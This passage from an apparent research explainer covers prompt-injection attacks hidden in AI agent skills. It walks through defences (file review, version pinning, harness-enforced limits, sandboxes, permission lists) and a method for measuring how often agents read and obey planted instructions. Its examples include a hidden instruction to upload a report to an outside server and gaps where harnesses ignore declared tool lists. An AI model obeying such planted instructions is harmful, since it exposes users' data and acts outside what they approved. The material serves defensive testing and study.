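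| Fujinuma: rewriting in advance | OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.5% | 5.0% | 88% | 81% |

For Sonnet 4.5, removing planted text before the agent read it worked better than warning the agent about it. The policy that Day and colleagues put in AGENTS.md had a larger effect than either set of rules in the table, but it prohibited almost the exact action that the attack specified.

### Review and version pinning

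A review has to cover both a skill's text and its supporting files, including any code. Jin and colleagues tested this indirectly by removing the supporting files that contributed to 60 of their attacks. In 20 cases, the attack depended on something that a file did or stored, such as a program that ran during the task, and removing the files cut the number of successful attacks from an average of 11.3 to 1. In the other 40, the files mainly carried or reinforced written instructions. Removing them made little difference (15 successes on average before, 14 after) because much of the attack was also in the skill's text.

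The review applies only to the version the reviewer saw. Pinning makes the harness use only that version. The harness can store a hash, a short code calculated from the files' contents, and ask for new approval if the hash changes. Li and colleagues point out that this would interrupt the user at every update, and suggest asking only when a change could significantly affect the skill's behaviour. The size of a change would be a poor guide to its effect, since one added line redirected the agent in the PowerPoint demonstration.

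A hash of the folder doesn't cover anything the skill fetches from elsewhere. Li and colleagues cite a survey in which 17,822 of 142,836 published skills, or about 12 per cent, referred to untrusted outside sources of instructions. A script may also install the latest version of another program each time it runs. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) proposes pinning everything a skill depends on and checking, when the agent acts, that the dependencies are still the ones the user approved. Pinning can't work for a web page that is supposed to change, such as a news site.

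### Limits that hold whatever the agent has read

Suppose a hidden instruction tells the agent to send a finished report to an outside server, but the harness allows connections only to the company's own server. The upload fails even if the agent reads the instruction, misses every warning and obeys, or if a script the agent never read attempts the upload. Because the harness blocks the connection itself, this defence works however much of the skill document the agent reads. In the formula, H is zero for this attack, so the values of R and C don't matter.

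*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, that applies this principle. The sandbox blocks any action that uses a resource the skill hasn't declared. But an action can be harmful even if it uses only resources the skill legitimately needs. A skill for editing project files has to be able to change them, and one that sends email can send a message to the wrong person.

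Blocking individual actions may also fail to stop the rest of an attack. Jin and colleagues added checks to Claude Code that blocked certain commands and scanned for passwords and suspicious instructions. The checks blocked eight tool calls in six cases, but the attack still succeeded in four of them. Overall, attacks succeeded in 20 of 60 cases with the checks and 19 without them. The blocked calls were mostly openly destructive commands, and many of the attacks could do harm in other ways.

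A limit also fails if the harness doesn't enforce it. A skill's header can list the tools it may use, but the format's specification doesn't require a harness to act on the list. According to Li and colleagues' analysis, first published in April 2026, Claude Code applies the list when it authorises tool calls, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, doesn't read it. A skill tested in Claude Code could therefore have access to more tools in an application built with the SDK.

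Even a strictly enforced list offers little protection if a malicious author wrote it, because the author can list every tool. The user or their organisation therefore has to set the limits or approve them. *SkillGuard* (2026) proposes that each skill declare its permissions in a form users can inspect, and that the harness check every tool call against them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that people tire of approving requests and tend to grant too much access. It also notes that few agents offer detailed permissions.

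Li and colleagues report that Claude Code can isolate a skill from the user's files and the network, but the skill format doesn't require this. Without isolation, a skill's scripts can run with the same access to the computer as the user.

### How to test an agent or a defence

A falling attack success rate doesn't show whether a defence lowered reach, compliance or the harm from each attempt. A test that separates them has six steps:

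1. Name the model, the harness and its version, and state how the agent loads the skill. In *SkillSafetyBench*, attacks on GLM-5.1 succeeded in 50.3 per cent of cases in Codex and 33.5 per cent in Claude Code. *SkillScope* (2026) offers a useful design for such comparisons, since it ran the same 95 modified skills in four harnesses.
2. Record every line that enters the context of the agent and its subagents, including text that the harness inserts. Note which lines arrived before the first consequential action.
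3. Confirm that the agent received the entire hidden instruction before counting a run towards reach. Opening the file isn't enough.
4. Move the instruction to several positions while keeping its wording the same. Include runs without the instruction, to measure how often the agent takes the harmful action anyway.
5. Report R and C separately, with the number of runs behind each. Among runs in which the agent read the instruction, distinguish refusals, failed attempts and cases in which the agent ignored it. In the *SkillShield* tests, GPT-oss-120B had an attack success rate of only 7.4 per cent with one set of rules, but it refused just 0.1 per cent of the requests. Nearly all of the other attempts failed before they did harm.
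6. Repeat the runs. Jin and colleagues ran the same 60 cases three times and counted 25, 25 and 29 successful attacks. In one group of ten cases, the count rose from 2 in the first run to 6 in each of the others.

A made-up example shows how a test without these steps can mislead. A team puts a hidden instruction on line 340 of a 400-line SKILL.md and runs two agents 100 times each. Agent A follows the instruction in 6 runs and agent B in 12, so the team concludes that A is better at resisting attacks. The team then checks the transcripts and finds the following.

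| | Runs that read line 340 | Runs that obeyed | Reach | Compliance | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 8 | 6 | 8% | 75% | 6% |
| Agent B | 96 | 12 | 96% | 12.5% | 12% |

Agent A usually stopped reading at line 220. When it did read the instruction, it obeyed in 6 of 8 runs, while B obeyed 12.5 per cent of the time. A's compliance rate is uncertain with so few runs (the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 41 to 93 per cent), but even the bottom of that range is far above B's rate.

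The team then moves the instruction to line 20, which both agents read in every run. If each agent still complies at the same rate when it reads the instruction, the attack success rate rises to about 75 per cent for A and stays near 12 per cent for B. A harness update that inserted the whole file could raise A's rate in the same way, without any change to the model or the skill. To measure A's compliance at line 340 more precisely in the original harness, the team would need about 1,250 runs to get 100 in which A read the instruction.
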